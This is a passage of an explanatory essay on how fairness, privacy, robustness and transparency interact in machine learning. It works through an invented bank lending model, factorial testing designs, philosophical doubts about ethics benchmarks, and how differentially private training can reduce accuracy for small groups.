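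| Accuracy and privacy | Mostly harmful | Differential privacy usually costs a little accuracy overall, and can cost minorities much more |
| Accuracy and explainability | Mostly harmful | Developers may choose a simpler, less accurate model because they can explain it |
| Fairness and robustness | Mixed | Resisting attacks can widen gaps between groups, but resisting word swaps such as "he" for "she" can narrow them |
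| Fairness and privacy | Mostly harmful | Differential privacy tends to reduce fairness, though special methods soften the effect |
| Fairness and transparency | Mixed | Disclosure exposes unfairness, but also helps people game the system |
| Privacy and robustness | Helpful | Developers can build both into one training method |
| Transparency and explainability | Helpful | Developers who understand a system well enough to explain it can also disclose how it works |
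| Transparency with privacy and robustness | Mostly harmful | Published details help attackers identify people or make the model fail |

Four of the ten entries concern accuracy, which is not one of the bank's principles. Of the other six, two are harmful, two helpful and two mixed.

Cresswell's survey reports that privacy and robustness harm each other, while the survey by Sanderson and colleagues reports that they go well together. Both can be right, because Cresswell describes standard techniques applied one on top of the other, and Sanderson and colleagues describe methods designed to provide both. Whether privacy conflicts with security therefore depends on the techniques, so the bank has to say which privacy and security techniques it means.

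Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, differ from Cresswell on fairness and privacy. They think the two often reinforce each other but can conflict when privacy protections reduce accuracy most for sensitive groups.

They also offer a theoretical reason to consider the principles together. In their account, each principle requires the model's behaviour to stay the same under a different kind of change. For privacy, the change is the removal of one person's record from the training data; for fairness, a change of group; and for robustness, a change in the conditions in which people use the model. A purely statistical fix may be enough to meet one principle on a fixed dataset. Meeting several at once is harder because the developer has to know which patterns in the data reflect stable causes and which are accidental,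 and generally can't tell from the data alone.

So Cresswell has shown that harmful interactions exist for standard techniques, but not how common or large they are. That may be enough for the bank, because it plans to use private training, which researchers have seen widen accuracy gaps. Measuring the gap again is a small burden compared with a year of unfair lending, so the bank should measure it whether the odds of harm are 20% or 90%.

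### Three kinds of link

The word "interaction" covers several relations between principles, and they call for different tests.

Sometimes one principle presupposes another. Sanderson and colleagues treat transparency as a necessary component of accountability. They left accountability out of their catalogue partly for that reason and partly because it is hard to quantify. Suppose a customer complains about a refusal, and the bank has a named owner for the model but no record of which version made the decision or what data went into it. The owner has the authority to investigate but lacks the records to do so, yet the bank would still pass an accountability test that only checked for an owner. Checking first that the necessary records exist would fix this. The bank can show them to a trusted auditor without making them public, so accountability requires some transparency towards the right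 people but still allows a good deal of secrecy.

Testing for one principle can also compromise another. A fairness audit needs customers' group labels, which could be leaked or stolen even if the audit finds no accuracy gap and nobody changes the model. Under differential privacy, part of this privacy loss can be measured, because each use of the private records to estimate fairness uses up some of the privacy budget. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan describe work by Yaghini and colleagues, who trained a model for both fairness and privacy and estimated its fairness on a public dataset so that the estimates would not use up the budget. However, the people in a public dataset may not resemble a bank's customers.

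Finally, improving a system on one principle can change how well it does on another, as when noise that the bank adds for privacy widens the accuracy gap. Most of Cresswell's examples are of this kind. A careful reader could tell from the test descriptions alone that accountability needs records, or that a fairness audit needs sensitive data, but it takes an experiment to find out how private training affects the gap.

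### Measures that need two principles

Running every separate test on the same version of the model on the same day still isn't enough. Say the bank's training data covers 1,000 customers, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The privacy team runs a membership inference attack, which identifies 20 of the customers, or 2%, under the team's threshold of 3%. The fairness team finds no accuracy gap between the groups, and both teams' results are correct.

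Suppose that nine of the 20 customers were from group A and eleven from group B. The attack has identified 1% of group A and 11% of group B, so a customer in group B is eleven times as likely to be exposed. Nobody could work this out from the two reports, because an overall rate of 2% and an accuracy gap of zero are consistent with almost any split. A tester can find the difference only by combining the attack results with the group labels.

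Privacy leakage for each group is a combined measure because it involves both privacy and fairness. Testers can easily construct others, since almost any metric can be computed group by group. Cresswell mentions explanation fidelity, which often differs between groups. A bank's stated reasons for refusing a loan might be accurate for group A and misleading for group B. The average fidelity of 93% in a transparency report would conceal this difference.

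An ordinary test can even be misleading. According to Cresswell, training a model for fairness can improve protection against standard membership inference attacks, because the model then treats different groups more alike. But it can also make people more vulnerable to attacks that take into account which group they belong to. A privacy team that reran only its usual attack after the fairness team's work would report an improvement and miss the increased vulnerability.

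Combined measures have problems of their own. One proposed fairness standard for conformal prediction, for example, requires the set of possible answers to include the right one equally often for every group. If the model is worse at judging group B, the bank can meet this standard only by giving loan officers larger sets for group B's applicants. People make better decisions with smaller sets, so meeting the standard would make the officers' decisions less equal, with worse decisions for group B than for group A.

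The privacy team should add leakage per group to its own test, as a supporter of separate testing could reply, and this would give the bank a better privacy test. But somebody has to think about fairness to add it, and Rismani and colleagues counted few measures that span two principles, which suggests that this happens rarely.

### A two-by-two experiment

Suppose the bank is considering two interventions, one for fairness and one for privacy. To test them jointly, it trains four versions of the model on the same data: one with neither intervention, one with each alone, and one with both. It then measures each version's accuracy gap on the same test set. These results are invented and given in percentage points.

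| Accuracy gap | Without privacy intervention | With privacy intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Without fairness intervention | 6 | 10 |
| With fairness intervention | 2 | 9 |

By itself, the fairness intervention narrows the gap by 4 points, from 6 to 2. The privacy intervention by itself widens it by 4 points, from 6 to 10. If these effects simply added up, the version with both would have a gap of 6 − 4 + 4 = 6. Its gap is actually 9. The extra 3 points are the interaction in the statistician's sense, the part of the combined effect that the separate effects don't add up to:

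interaction = both − fairness only − privacy only + neither = 9 − 2 − 10 + 6 = 3

The table's columns show that the fairness intervention removes 4 points from the gap when used alone, but only 1 point when combined with the privacy intervention. The privacy intervention therefore makes the fairness intervention 3 points less effective.

Two teams working separately would have correctly reported changes of −4 and +4. A manager who read both reports would reasonably conclude that the changes cancelled out and the gap was still 6. If the bank's threshold were 7, the bank would expect the model to pass and release it, even though it fails.

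Measuring fairness again after the last change, which is Cresswell's main request, would catch that failure. The full experiment also shows that the failure occurs because the fairness fix has almost stopped working. The bank should therefore look for a fix that works alongside private training. Cresswell's examples mostly concern effects like the +4, in which a technique for one principle changes the score on another. They support measuring every principle after every change, but they don't show how often the separate effects fail to add up.

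Medical researchers use the same design to study treatments with several parts. *Optimizing cognitive-behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorder* describes a clinical trial that tests four components of therapy in all 16 combinations. To estimate the effect of one component, the researchers compare the eight combinations that include it with the eight that don't, so every patient contributes to every estimate. The same calculation works for the bank. The effect of the privacy intervention is 4 points without the fairness intervention and 7 points with it, so its average effect is 5.5 points. The average effect of the fairness intervention is a reduction of 2.5 points.

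The bank can also run its membership inference attack on each of the four models and measure their robust accuracy, explanation fidelity and leakage per group. Each metric gives another two-by-two table, and the bank doesn't have to train any more models.

The bank has to train each version more than once, because training involves chance. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan ran each experiment five times. When they corrected a face classifier for fairness, the remaining gap in error rates between the sexes averaged 10.9 points, with a standard deviation of 2.8 between runs. Suppose the bank's accuracy gaps vary by a standard deviation of 3 points. The interaction combines four of them, so with one run of each version its standard deviation is √4 × 3 = 6 points, and an estimate of 3 could easily be due to chance. With n runs of each version, the standard deviation is 6/√n. Five runs reduce it to 2.7,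 which is still too large to distinguish an interaction of 3 points from chance. Reducing it to 1 takes 36 runs of each version, or 144 in all, which is manageable for a small loan model that trains in minutes but infeasible for a large language model.

### Choosing among the tested models

Once the bank has measured several versions on several metrics, it can find the Pareto frontier, the set of options that nobody can improve on one metric without a loss on another. Suppose the two private versions both have ε = 1 and the other two have no privacy guarantee. The bank can discard the unmodified version, because the version with only the fairness intervention has a smaller accuracy gap (2 points against 6) and neither has a privacy guarantee. It can also discard the version with only privacy, because the version with both interventions has a slightly smaller gap (9 against 10) and the same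 ε. The bank needs a debate about values only to choose between the remaining two, because the privacy guarantee comes with 7 more points of accuracy gap.

The frontier excludes fewer versions as the bank adds metrics. Suppose the bank adds overall accuracy, which is 88% for the unmodified model, 87% with the fairness intervention, 85% with the privacy intervention and 84% with both. Both discarded versions return to the frontier, because each is more accurate than the version that beat it before. With five principles and a few metrics for each, nearly every version might be on the frontier, and the bank would have to use its thresholds and priorities to narrow the choice.

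Cresswell recommends setting those priorities before development starts, after consulting the developers, the users and the people the model will judge. This is good advice because a team that ranks its principles afterwards may favour the ones on which its model did well. Before using a technique, developers should look up its known interactions and estimate how likely and how severe each would be. If a measured harm is small, they can accept it. When they can't avoid a compromise, they should go back to the priorities they agreed on at the start.

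Cresswell wants researchers to have shared test datasets that include minority groups, private information and ambiguous cases, so that a single benchmark can reveal tensions between principles. Reporting standards would make it harder to publish a fairness method while omitting a privacy score that got worse. Cresswell also suggests a searchable registry of known interactions, and research into adjusting the settings of all the techniques at once to find models beyond the current frontier. This research is only proposed, so it doesn't show that such models exist.

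Some people would object that accuracy matters most, because a fair and private model that makes bad predictions is useless. Cresswell replies that an accurate model is also useless if the law doesn't allow anyone to deploy it. That is a good reason to meet legal requirements for fairness and privacy, but a bank could test for each requirement separately. It needs joint testing to find out how much accuracy it must give up to meet all of them in the same model.

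Another objection is that some conflicts may be fundamental, so looking for a model that satisfies everyone would waste time. Cresswell agrees that such conflicts may exist and wants theorists to prove where they are, so that developers know when to stop looking and start compromising. This objection doesn't count against joint testing, because a bank facing a real conflict has even more need to know what it would give up with each choice.

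### The cost of testing every combination

The most practical objection to testing the principles together is the amount of training it requires. If each intervention can be on or off, k interventions make 2^k combinations, which is 4 for two interventions, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. With five runs of each combination, ten interventions would take 5,120 rounds of training. Cresswell considers the objection that working on so many aspects at once is unrealistic, and replies that developers can prioritise, evaluate the risks and watch for surprises. In practice, this means the bank has to decide which combinations to leave untested.

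The bank can test all 32 combinations of its five interventions without training 32 models, because some interventions act on a finished model, such as producing explanations or changing the score that a group needs for approval. If only three of the five require retraining, the bank can train eight models and switch the other two interventions on and off in each.

Statisticians use fractional designs, which test a carefully chosen part of the full set of possible combinations. *Multiphase optimization of a multicomponent intervention for informal dementia caregivers*, another trial protocol, cuts 32 combinations of five components to 16. The researchers expect to estimate the average effect of each component and the interaction of each pair. Together with the overall average, that makes 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 quantities to estimate from 16 combinations, so the design can't also estimate how three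 or more components interact.

A smaller example shows what can go wrong. Let the bank add adversarial training to its two interventions, which makes eight combinations, and suppose it tests only four: each intervention alone, and all three together. Suppose also that adversarial training has no effect at all on the accuracy gap. From the earlier table, the gaps will then be 2 with fairness alone, 10 with privacy alone, 6 with adversarial training alone, and 9 with all three. To estimate the effect of adversarial training, the bank compares the versions that have it with those that don't:

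with: (6 + 9) / 2 = 7.5

without: (2 + 10) / 2 = 6

Adversarial training seems to widen the gap by 1.5 points, although it has no effect on the gap. The 1.5 points are half of the interaction between fairness and privacy, which these four versions can't separate from the effect of adversarial training. Statisticians call this confounding, and NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, describes it as a drawback of such a design. If the security team didn't know about it, they might drop a harmless protection.

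Larger designs confound the effects people care about only with interactions among more interventions, which statisticians usually assume are small. Connor and Young (1961), in *Fractional Factorial Designs for Experiments With Factors at Two and Three Levels*, explicitly assume that all interactions among three or more factors are negligible. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* discusses a trial with seven components in which the apparent effect of one component might partly come from particular combinations of four or five components. The paper considers this unlikely but acknowledges that the design can't rule it out.

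There is very little evidence on whether the assumption is safe for AI. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan found no earlier work on combining more than two of the protections they studied. They tried a few sets of three and reported that these worked, but they had built the sets from pairs that were already compatible. A bank that uses a fractional design is therefore relying on a practice that has generally worked well in other fields, and it would be wise to test the complete combination it plans to release.

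The other way to reduce testing is to rank possible interactions by risk and test the most worrying first. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, offer a method that lists, for each protection and each risk, the features of a model that tend to go with it. Adversarial training, for example, tends to make a model behave more differently on records from its training data than on new ones. Membership inference attacks exploit that difference, so a tester would put this pair near the top of the list. They used the method to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and their experiments confirmed both. The method gives the direction of an effect but not its size, so the tester still has to guess which interactions would do the most damage.

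Those guesses may be poor, and the list will omit any interaction that nobody has thought of. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) warn in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* that teams assessing risks may overlook some events, misjudge the likelihood and severity of others, and lack the expertise they need.

In a 2024 study of paired protections, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan devised a short series of questions for predicting conflicts without an experiment. The main ones are whether the later protection overwrites the earlier one and whether it removes something the earlier one relies on. For instance, a watermark that works through a hidden backdoor is unlikely to survive a treatment that removes backdoors. The questions gave the right answer for 27 of the 30 pairs, which is impressive for a method that takes so little effort, but a quick check like this can still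 miss things.

However, all three mistakes were conflicts that the questions had failed to predict. In one, the researchers used adversarial training and then pruned the model, removing some of its parameters to get rid of backdoors. Robust accuracy on pictures of clothing fell from 77% with adversarial training alone to 46% with both. On pictures of faces it fell from 37% to zero, and no setting they tried resolved the conflict. Ordinary accuracy on the faces was 80%, so a team that checked only that would have missed the problem. The bank can reasonably skip most of its 32 combinations, but it should run every test on the one it intends to release.

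## The case that neither kind of test measures ethics

Suppose the version of the model that the bank plans to release passes every test, and the bank wants to announce that its model is ethical. Some philosophers think no set of tests could support that announcement. They conclude that the argument over separate and joint testing rests on a mistake about what the tests measure.

The philosopher LaCroix and the AI researcher Luccioni make the most direct argument for this view. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022, revised 2025), they argue that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is.

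### What an ethics benchmark would need

A benchmark consists of a dataset and a metric that compares a model's answers with the correct ones, which researchers call the ground truth. LaCroix gives the example of ImageNet in *A Category Mistake*, a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association. ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million labelled pictures, and a common metric is the share of pictures for which a model's first guess matches the label. Some labels are wrong, but people can correct them because there is a fact about whether a picture shows a dog.

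An ethics benchmark would need a set of situations and the morally correct decision in each. Some researchers have tried to use moral dilemmas for this, but LaCroix and Luccioni argue that these "have no right answer, by design." In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you switch it to a track where it will kill one. In another version, you can save the five only by pushing somebody off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Some utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, would act in both cases. A follower of Kant would refuse to push, because pushing uses a person merely as a means. Philosophers use these cases to bring out such disagreements, so the cases are a poor source of correct answers for a benchmark.

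Researchers could take the answers from the public instead. The Moral Machine Experiment was an online game in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. A developer could score a car by how often its choices match the majority's. But the developer wanted to know what the car ought to do, and the data show only what most players said they preferred. LaCroix objects that researchers who treat those preferences as the right answers are mistaking a proxy for ethics.

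Better data would solve the problem only if there were moral facts to record. Moral realists think there are, and that "murder is wrong" is true whatever anyone believes. Emotivists think the sentence expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false, and error theorists think all such claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni leave this dispute open, but argue that if realism is false there is no ground truth for an ethics benchmark, and that developers who build one assume realism without defending it.

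They consider the objection that a moral benchmark may not need moral facts, just as a developer can test whether a model recognises pictures of unicorns even though unicorns don't exist. They reply that the pictures exist and that people agree on what a unicorn looks like. A developer could similarly test whether a model follows social conventions, but those vary between societies, and the test would still be a proxy for ethics.

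Their last premise, the "long tail" problem, is meant to hold even if realism is true. No dataset can cover the world's endless unusual situations, so a system in use for long enough will encounter some that nobody tested. A chess program may lose a game as a result, but a car or a medical system may kill somebody.

### How far the argument goes

The long tail premise proves too much, because it would also imply that driving tests don't measure driving. An examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and never sees most of the situations the learner will meet, yet the test still measures something about driving. Untested cases are a good reason not to treat a pass as a guarantee, especially when mistakes are serious, but a failure is still informative. So if there are moral facts and people can know some of them, a benchmark could measure part of ethics, though it could never certify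 a system as ethical.

The other half of the argument also has a gap, because some philosophers who reject realism still think that some moral views are better than others, for instance because they are more consistent or better informed. A benchmark might use those views as its answers. Ordinary moral disagreement is a simpler reason for developers to be cautious than the dispute about realism. Even if there are moral facts, the bank would have to know what they are, and informed people disagree about what fair lending requires. Nearly everyone agrees on easier questions, such as whether to help someone poison a neighbour. A test made of easy questions could identify a model that gives clearly unethical answers, but it wouldn't help the bank choose between two models that both pass.

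A benchmark can have labelled answers and still measure something other than ethics. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, examined ETHICS, a widely cited benchmark with sections named after utilitarianism, deontology (the ethics of duties) and virtue ethics. In the utilitarian section, a model picks the more pleasant of two scenarios, but many utilitarians think more than pleasure matters. The deontology section tests whether a model can follow rules, which some utilitarians also value. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who trained as philosophers, relabelled 100 random items from each section. They disagreed with the benchmark's answers on 19% of the utilitarian pairs, and found that a model could answer 18% of the deontology items by knowing only what is physically impossible.

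These faults are serious, but they come partly from poor benchmark construction. To call a label poor, the reviewers had to think another answer was better. Their evidence therefore makes a stronger case for checking construct validity than for giving up on ethics benchmarks.

The 2025 paper lists "unit testing" among its keywords but never discusses it, though its argument is easy to extend to unit tests. A unit test runs one small piece of software and compares the result with an answer the programmer already knows. The bank can write one that checks whether its program calculates interest correctly, or an automated check that fails whenever the accuracy gap exceeds 2 points, but before it can test whether a refusal was just, somebody has to decide which refusals are just.

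### A stated standard and ethics itself

Most of the bank's metrics don't need moral facts as their ground truth. The gap in wrongful refusals depends on who repaid, and the success of a membership inference attack depends on whose records were in the training data. People make a moral claim when they call the refusal gap "fairness", or decide that a gap of 2 points is acceptable and one of 7 is not.

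Words like "fair" make this easy to miss because they describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call such concepts "thick". Calling a punishment cruel, for example, partly describes it and also condemns it. "Unfair" works the same way. A metric can record the descriptive part, such as how often a lending model wrongly refuses people in each of two groups. But you can accept that the two rates are equal and still sensibly ask whether the lending is fair, because you haven't yet accepted the evaluation. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can separate the two parts cleanly. If nobody can, a person with no grasp of why unfairness matters couldn't reliably choose what to count.

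Fairness is also what philosophers call an "essentially contested concept", meaning that reasonable people interpret it differently because they hold different moral and political views. More careful drafting won't remove that disagreement.

Meeting a stated standard is therefore different from being ethical. The bank's model could pass every test while the bank charges 40% interest to borrowers who don't understand the contract. None of the metrics described earlier for the five principles covers the interest rate. The test reports would all be correct, but announcing that the model is ethical would still mislead people. A battery cage that meets its floor-space rule raises the same problem.

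A failed test doesn't prove wrongdoing either. A lender might fail a test for equal approval rates because it gives cautious advice to people who would otherwise fall into debt. Somebody has to look at the reasons for the result, which the score doesn't include.

### The comparison with medicine

Most AI guidelines name similar principles. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that this agreement is less significant than it appears. Many of the guidelines resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, but AI development lacks four things that make those principles work in medicine.

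Doctors have the common aim of patient health and a duty to put the patient's interests first. The bank's developers work for the bank, and the loan applicant is not their client. Medicine also has a long history of working out what a good doctor does, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for instance, was written after Nazi experiments on people. The codes of the main computing associations are short and theoretical by comparison, and developers come from many fields with different traditions.

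Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into decisions, including ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents from hard cases. Doctors rarely reason straight from a principle such as "do no harm"; they work within policies that already reflect it. A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, whereas a programmer expelled from a professional association can usually keep programming. Mittelstadt cites a study in which a leading computing association's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A review of workplace research found that codes made a difference only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

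Part of Mittelstadt's comparison is weaker than it was in 2019, because developers now have more legal accountability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, points out that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several places, including its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. This also makes the quality of the tests matter more. The paper reviews about 110 critiques of benchmarks and concludes that no benchmark is neutral, because building one always involves decisions about values. Mittelstadt's point about accountability was probably always weaker for banks than for start-ups, because banks were already among the more heavily regulated users of software.

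Mittelstadt argues that widespread agreement on a principle does not justify the norms and requirements that people derive from it. This is the part of his argument that matters most for testing, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with medicine. Each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification, so dozens of guidelines that endorse fairness do not help justify a 2-point threshold.

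Mittelstadt still recommends documentation, independent ethical audits and licences for developers of high-risk systems, and doesn't conclude that people should stop measuring. He describes ethics as "a process, not a destination", and objects to treating it as a design problem that engineers can finish.

### Whether there is a gap to bridge

People who turn principles into metrics often describe their work as bridging a gap between principle and practice. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, question this metaphor, which suggests that principles and practices are separate, that work proceeds in a line from one to the other, and that both stay fixed. The three start-ups they studied instead developed their principles and practices together, moved back and forth between them, and changed their values as circumstances changed.

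Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, similarly compares theory and practice to steering a ship. The person at the helm turns the wheel, sees how the ship responds, and uses that to decide how to turn it next. The bank could learn in the same way. Its accuracy gap of zero hid the wrongful refusals in group B. A team that noticed this might replace the metric, and might also realise for the first time that wrongful refusals were what it cared about. Trying to test the principle would then have made it clearer.

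In *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, Herzog and Blank object to the same view for a different reason. They argue that demands for clear, actionable rules can reduce ethics to technical implementation, particularly when the purpose is to win trust or speed up adoption.

Three start-ups are a small sample, and organisations already working on their principles are probably more reflective than most. Their experience also doesn't show that changing values midway is good practice. A bank that redefines fairness after every bad result will always pass. To prevent this, it can record which definition it used for each test, keep the old result, and justify the change without reference to the score. A team that does this can revise its principles and still run meaningful tests.

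### Testing against a declared standard

The natural reply to the sceptics is that a test can be valid for a stated interpretation of a principle in a stated context, without measuring ethics as such. The bank would report, without calling its model fair, that creditworthy applicants in groups A and B had nearly equal chances of a loan among last year's applications, and that its board had chosen this as its standard of fairness.

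Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin accept that ethical benchmarks make sense only relative to stated values and contexts, and credit the idea to LaCroix and Luccioni. In their 2022 draft, LaCroix and Luccioni suggest that researchers make claims of the form "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C". The published version omits this formula but keeps the recommendation to speak of values instead of ethics. They think "ethical" sounds objective, whereas values clearly belong to someone, so talking about values prompts people to ask which values and whose.

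To answer the second question, they cite a study of 100 influential machine learning papers. Performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers, and 79% had authors with ties to companies. Commercial incentives can also affect which values are chosen. Buyers may prefer a self-driving car that always protects its passengers, even if the right thing would sometimes be to swerve and put them at risk. At the bank, the board chooses the standard that applicants are subject to, so naming the board in the report at least lets them know whom to challenge.

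Anyone who gives this reply therefore accepts the sceptics' main claim, that the tests do not measure ethics itself. Nearly all of the tests can still be used, because few of them relied on the claim to measure ethics. Even the Moral Machine data could be used to test agreement with the people who played the game.

Speaking of values still leaves some difficulties. A model that follows the bank's values on last year's applications may not follow them on an unusual one next year. Narrowing the context helps, but the model will still meet cases nobody tested. A declared standard can also be bad. If the board declared that fairness meant refusing everyone from a poor district equally, a test could show perfect compliance. To criticise the board, you would need an ethical argument that its values were wrong, not a measurement.

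### What would follow for separate and joint tests

If the sceptics are right, the bank can keep its separate tests, but it should report which definition, threshold and data it used, and who chose them, instead of just "passed fairness". It would also need a reason for each choice, since a good reason for the privacy threshold wouldn't justify the fairness threshold.

Joint testing wouldn't show whether the bank acts ethically either, only whether it meets its standards. If none of the five metrics covers the interest rate, reading them together won't cover it. A joint verdict also requires more stated value judgments than separate results do, because someone has to say how much fairness the bank may give up for privacy. An overall "ethics score" would be the most misleading report, since it would hide both the definitions and the weights in one number.

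But the sceptics haven't shown that the choice between separate and joint testing is a mistake. In the invented experiment, adding privacy noise widened the accuracy gap from 6 points to 10. The gap would have widened just as much if there were no moral facts and nobody used the word "fair", so there is still an engineering reason to measure privacy and the accuracy gap together.

Joint testing may suit Mittelstadt's view of ethics better than testing principles one at a time. Mittelstadt expects people who share a principle to derive conflicting requirements from it, and thinks the real work of AI ethics begins with resolving those conflicts. With joint test results, the bank's board and its applicants could argue about a specific conflict, such as whether to release the version with the smaller accuracy gap or the one with the privacy guarantee.

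## Whether improving one principle damages another

The bank example used invented numbers to show a choice between a smaller accuracy gap and a privacy guarantee. To find out whether such trade-offs occur in real models, researchers change one property of a model, keep the rest of the setup the same, and measure how the model's other properties change. Much of this work studies private training, which often reduces accuracy more for small groups than for large ones.

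### How private training works

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how to change each parameter to reduce the error on that example most quickly. If the model is badly wrong about an example, the gradient is usually large. In ordinary training, the computer averages the gradients and uses the result to adjust the parameters.

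Private training, known as DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), changes how the computer combines the gradients:

1. Clip each example's gradient. If it is larger than a limit C, shrink it to size C without changing its direction.
2. Average the clipped gradients.
3. Add random noise to the average.

For a batch of B examples, the noise has a standard deviation of z × C / B, where the developer chooses z. Clipping has to come first because noise can only hide a contribution whose maximum size is known. After clipping, no applicant can shift the total by more than C, so noise on the scale of C can conceal whether that applicant was in the data. A larger z or fewer training steps gives a smaller ε.

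Suppose the clipping limit is 1 and a batch has 90 applications from group A, each with a gradient of size 0.5, and 10 from group B, each with a gradient of size 4. Group B's gradients are larger because the model has been trained on few applications like these and still makes large errors on them.

| | Group A's total | Group B's total | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | 90 × 0.5 = 45 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 40 / 85 = 47% |
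| After clipping | 90 × 0.5 = 45 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 / 55 = 18% |

Group B's share of the total gradient size falls from 47% to 18%, even though the same rule applied to everyone and did not use group labels. This share is only a rough guide to influence, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel.

Raising the limit to 4 would mean that clipping affects nobody, but it would also increase the noise. With z = 0.8, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 0.8 when the limit is 1, and 3.2 when the limit is 4. If all the gradients within a group pointed the same way, group B's total would be 12.5 times the noise under either limit (10 / 0.8 or 40 / 3.2), while group A's would fall from 56 times the noise to 14 times. Raising the limit therefore restores group B's share without making its signal any clearer. It also makes the model less accurate for group A, which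 is the only reason the accuracy gap might narrow.

Private training limits how much any one person can affect the model, which can reduce accuracy for a small group because it depends on each of its few members having a large effect. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, prove a version of this for a simple neural network and simplified data. Their upper limit on the error that privacy adds for a group is inversely proportional to the group's share of the training data, so a group with a ninth as much data as another has a limit nine times as high, other things being equal. The limit also rises as the noise gets larger relative to the features that identify the group's correct answers. The real error may be well below this limit, but they also prove a lower limit on the average error that rises in the same circumstances.

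Longer training doesn't solve the problem. For a fixed ε, training with more steps requires more noise in each step. In Xu and Chen's analysis, the error from privacy grows with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps would double it.

### Rare digits and minority groups

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov drew attention to this problem in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. With ordinary training, the network was 97% accurate on the 8s and 99% accurate on the 2s, which were still plentiful. With differentially private training at an ε of about 6, it was 98% accurate on the 2s but only 77% accurate on the 8s.

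They also tried clipping and noise separately, which makes a two-by-two experiment like the bank's.

| Accuracy on the rare 8s | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Without clipping | 97% | 93% |
| With clipping | 93% | 77% |

Clipping and noise each lower accuracy by 4 points alone, but together they lower it by 20, from 97% to 77%. If the effects added up, the drop would be 8 points, so the other 12 come from the interaction. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that without clipping, the 8s' gradients are large enough to stand out from the noise, and that without noise, the clipped gradients can still adjust parts of the model that the other digits don't use. With both, the noise is about as large as the clipped gradients and obscures them.

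The pattern also appeared in more realistic tasks. When a model was trained to classify faces by gender using 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, adding privacy protection reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. The same happened with tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of 61,000 training examples. But group size wasn't the whole explanation, because in a set of wildlife pictures, the model trained with privacy protection still did well on reptiles, which were fairly rare.

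In 2023 de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that the unequal harm might disappear if developers chose settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) specifically for the private model. Most researchers had chosen these settings to suit an ordinary model, then reused them for the private one.

In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested whether making a model private makes it less fair, using six datasets and ε = 5. They trained an ordinary model and a private one with the same settings, then searched for better settings for the private model. Their error-rate gap is the larger of two differences between groups, in wrongful refusals and in wrongful approvals.

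| Data and groups | Did privacy widen the accuracy gap? | Did it widen the error-rate gap? | Accuracy gap after tuning the private model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | Yes | Yes | Narrower |
| Bar exam results, by sex | No | No | Narrower |
| Rearrest, by sex | Yes | No | No worse than without privacy |
| Employment, by difficulty seeing | No | Yes | No improvement |
| Faces, with or without glasses | Yes | Yes | No improvement |
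| Digits, 2s and rare 8s | Yes | Not applicable | No improvement |

Privacy lowered overall accuracy on all six datasets and widened the accuracy gap on four, so the 2019 finding is common but not universal. Tuning fully reversed the widening on only one of those four, so de Oliveira's remedy is unreliable. Tuning is still worth using because it always raised accuracy, and among the tuned models the more accurate ones usually had smaller gaps.

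The employment data should worry the bank most, because the error-rate gap grew there and a team that checked only the accuracy gap would have found no significant harm. The bank's norm concerns wrongful refusals, so the bank needs to measure those before and after private training.

Tuning also weakens privacy, because choosing the best combination of settings can reveal something about the data. Demelius and colleagues tried up to 384 combinations for each private model. If the bank leaves tuning out when it calculates the privacy loss, the ε it reports is too low.

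They also tested a variant of private training that shrinks every gradient in a batch by the same factor, instead of shrinking only the large ones. In the invented batch, dividing every gradient by 4 would keep group B's share at 47%, but it would leave both groups with the same ratio of signal to noise as raising the limit to 4. The variant significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on two of the six datasets, with or without tuning. It rarely did harm, so it is reasonable to try.

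Adding noise to data to protect privacy can harm people unequally even when nobody trains a model. *Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of links between fairness, interpretability and privacy, describes the noise that the US Census Bureau added to its 2020 figures. Researchers later found that decisions based on such figures could give school districts unfair shares of a budget.

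### How other improvements can expose training data

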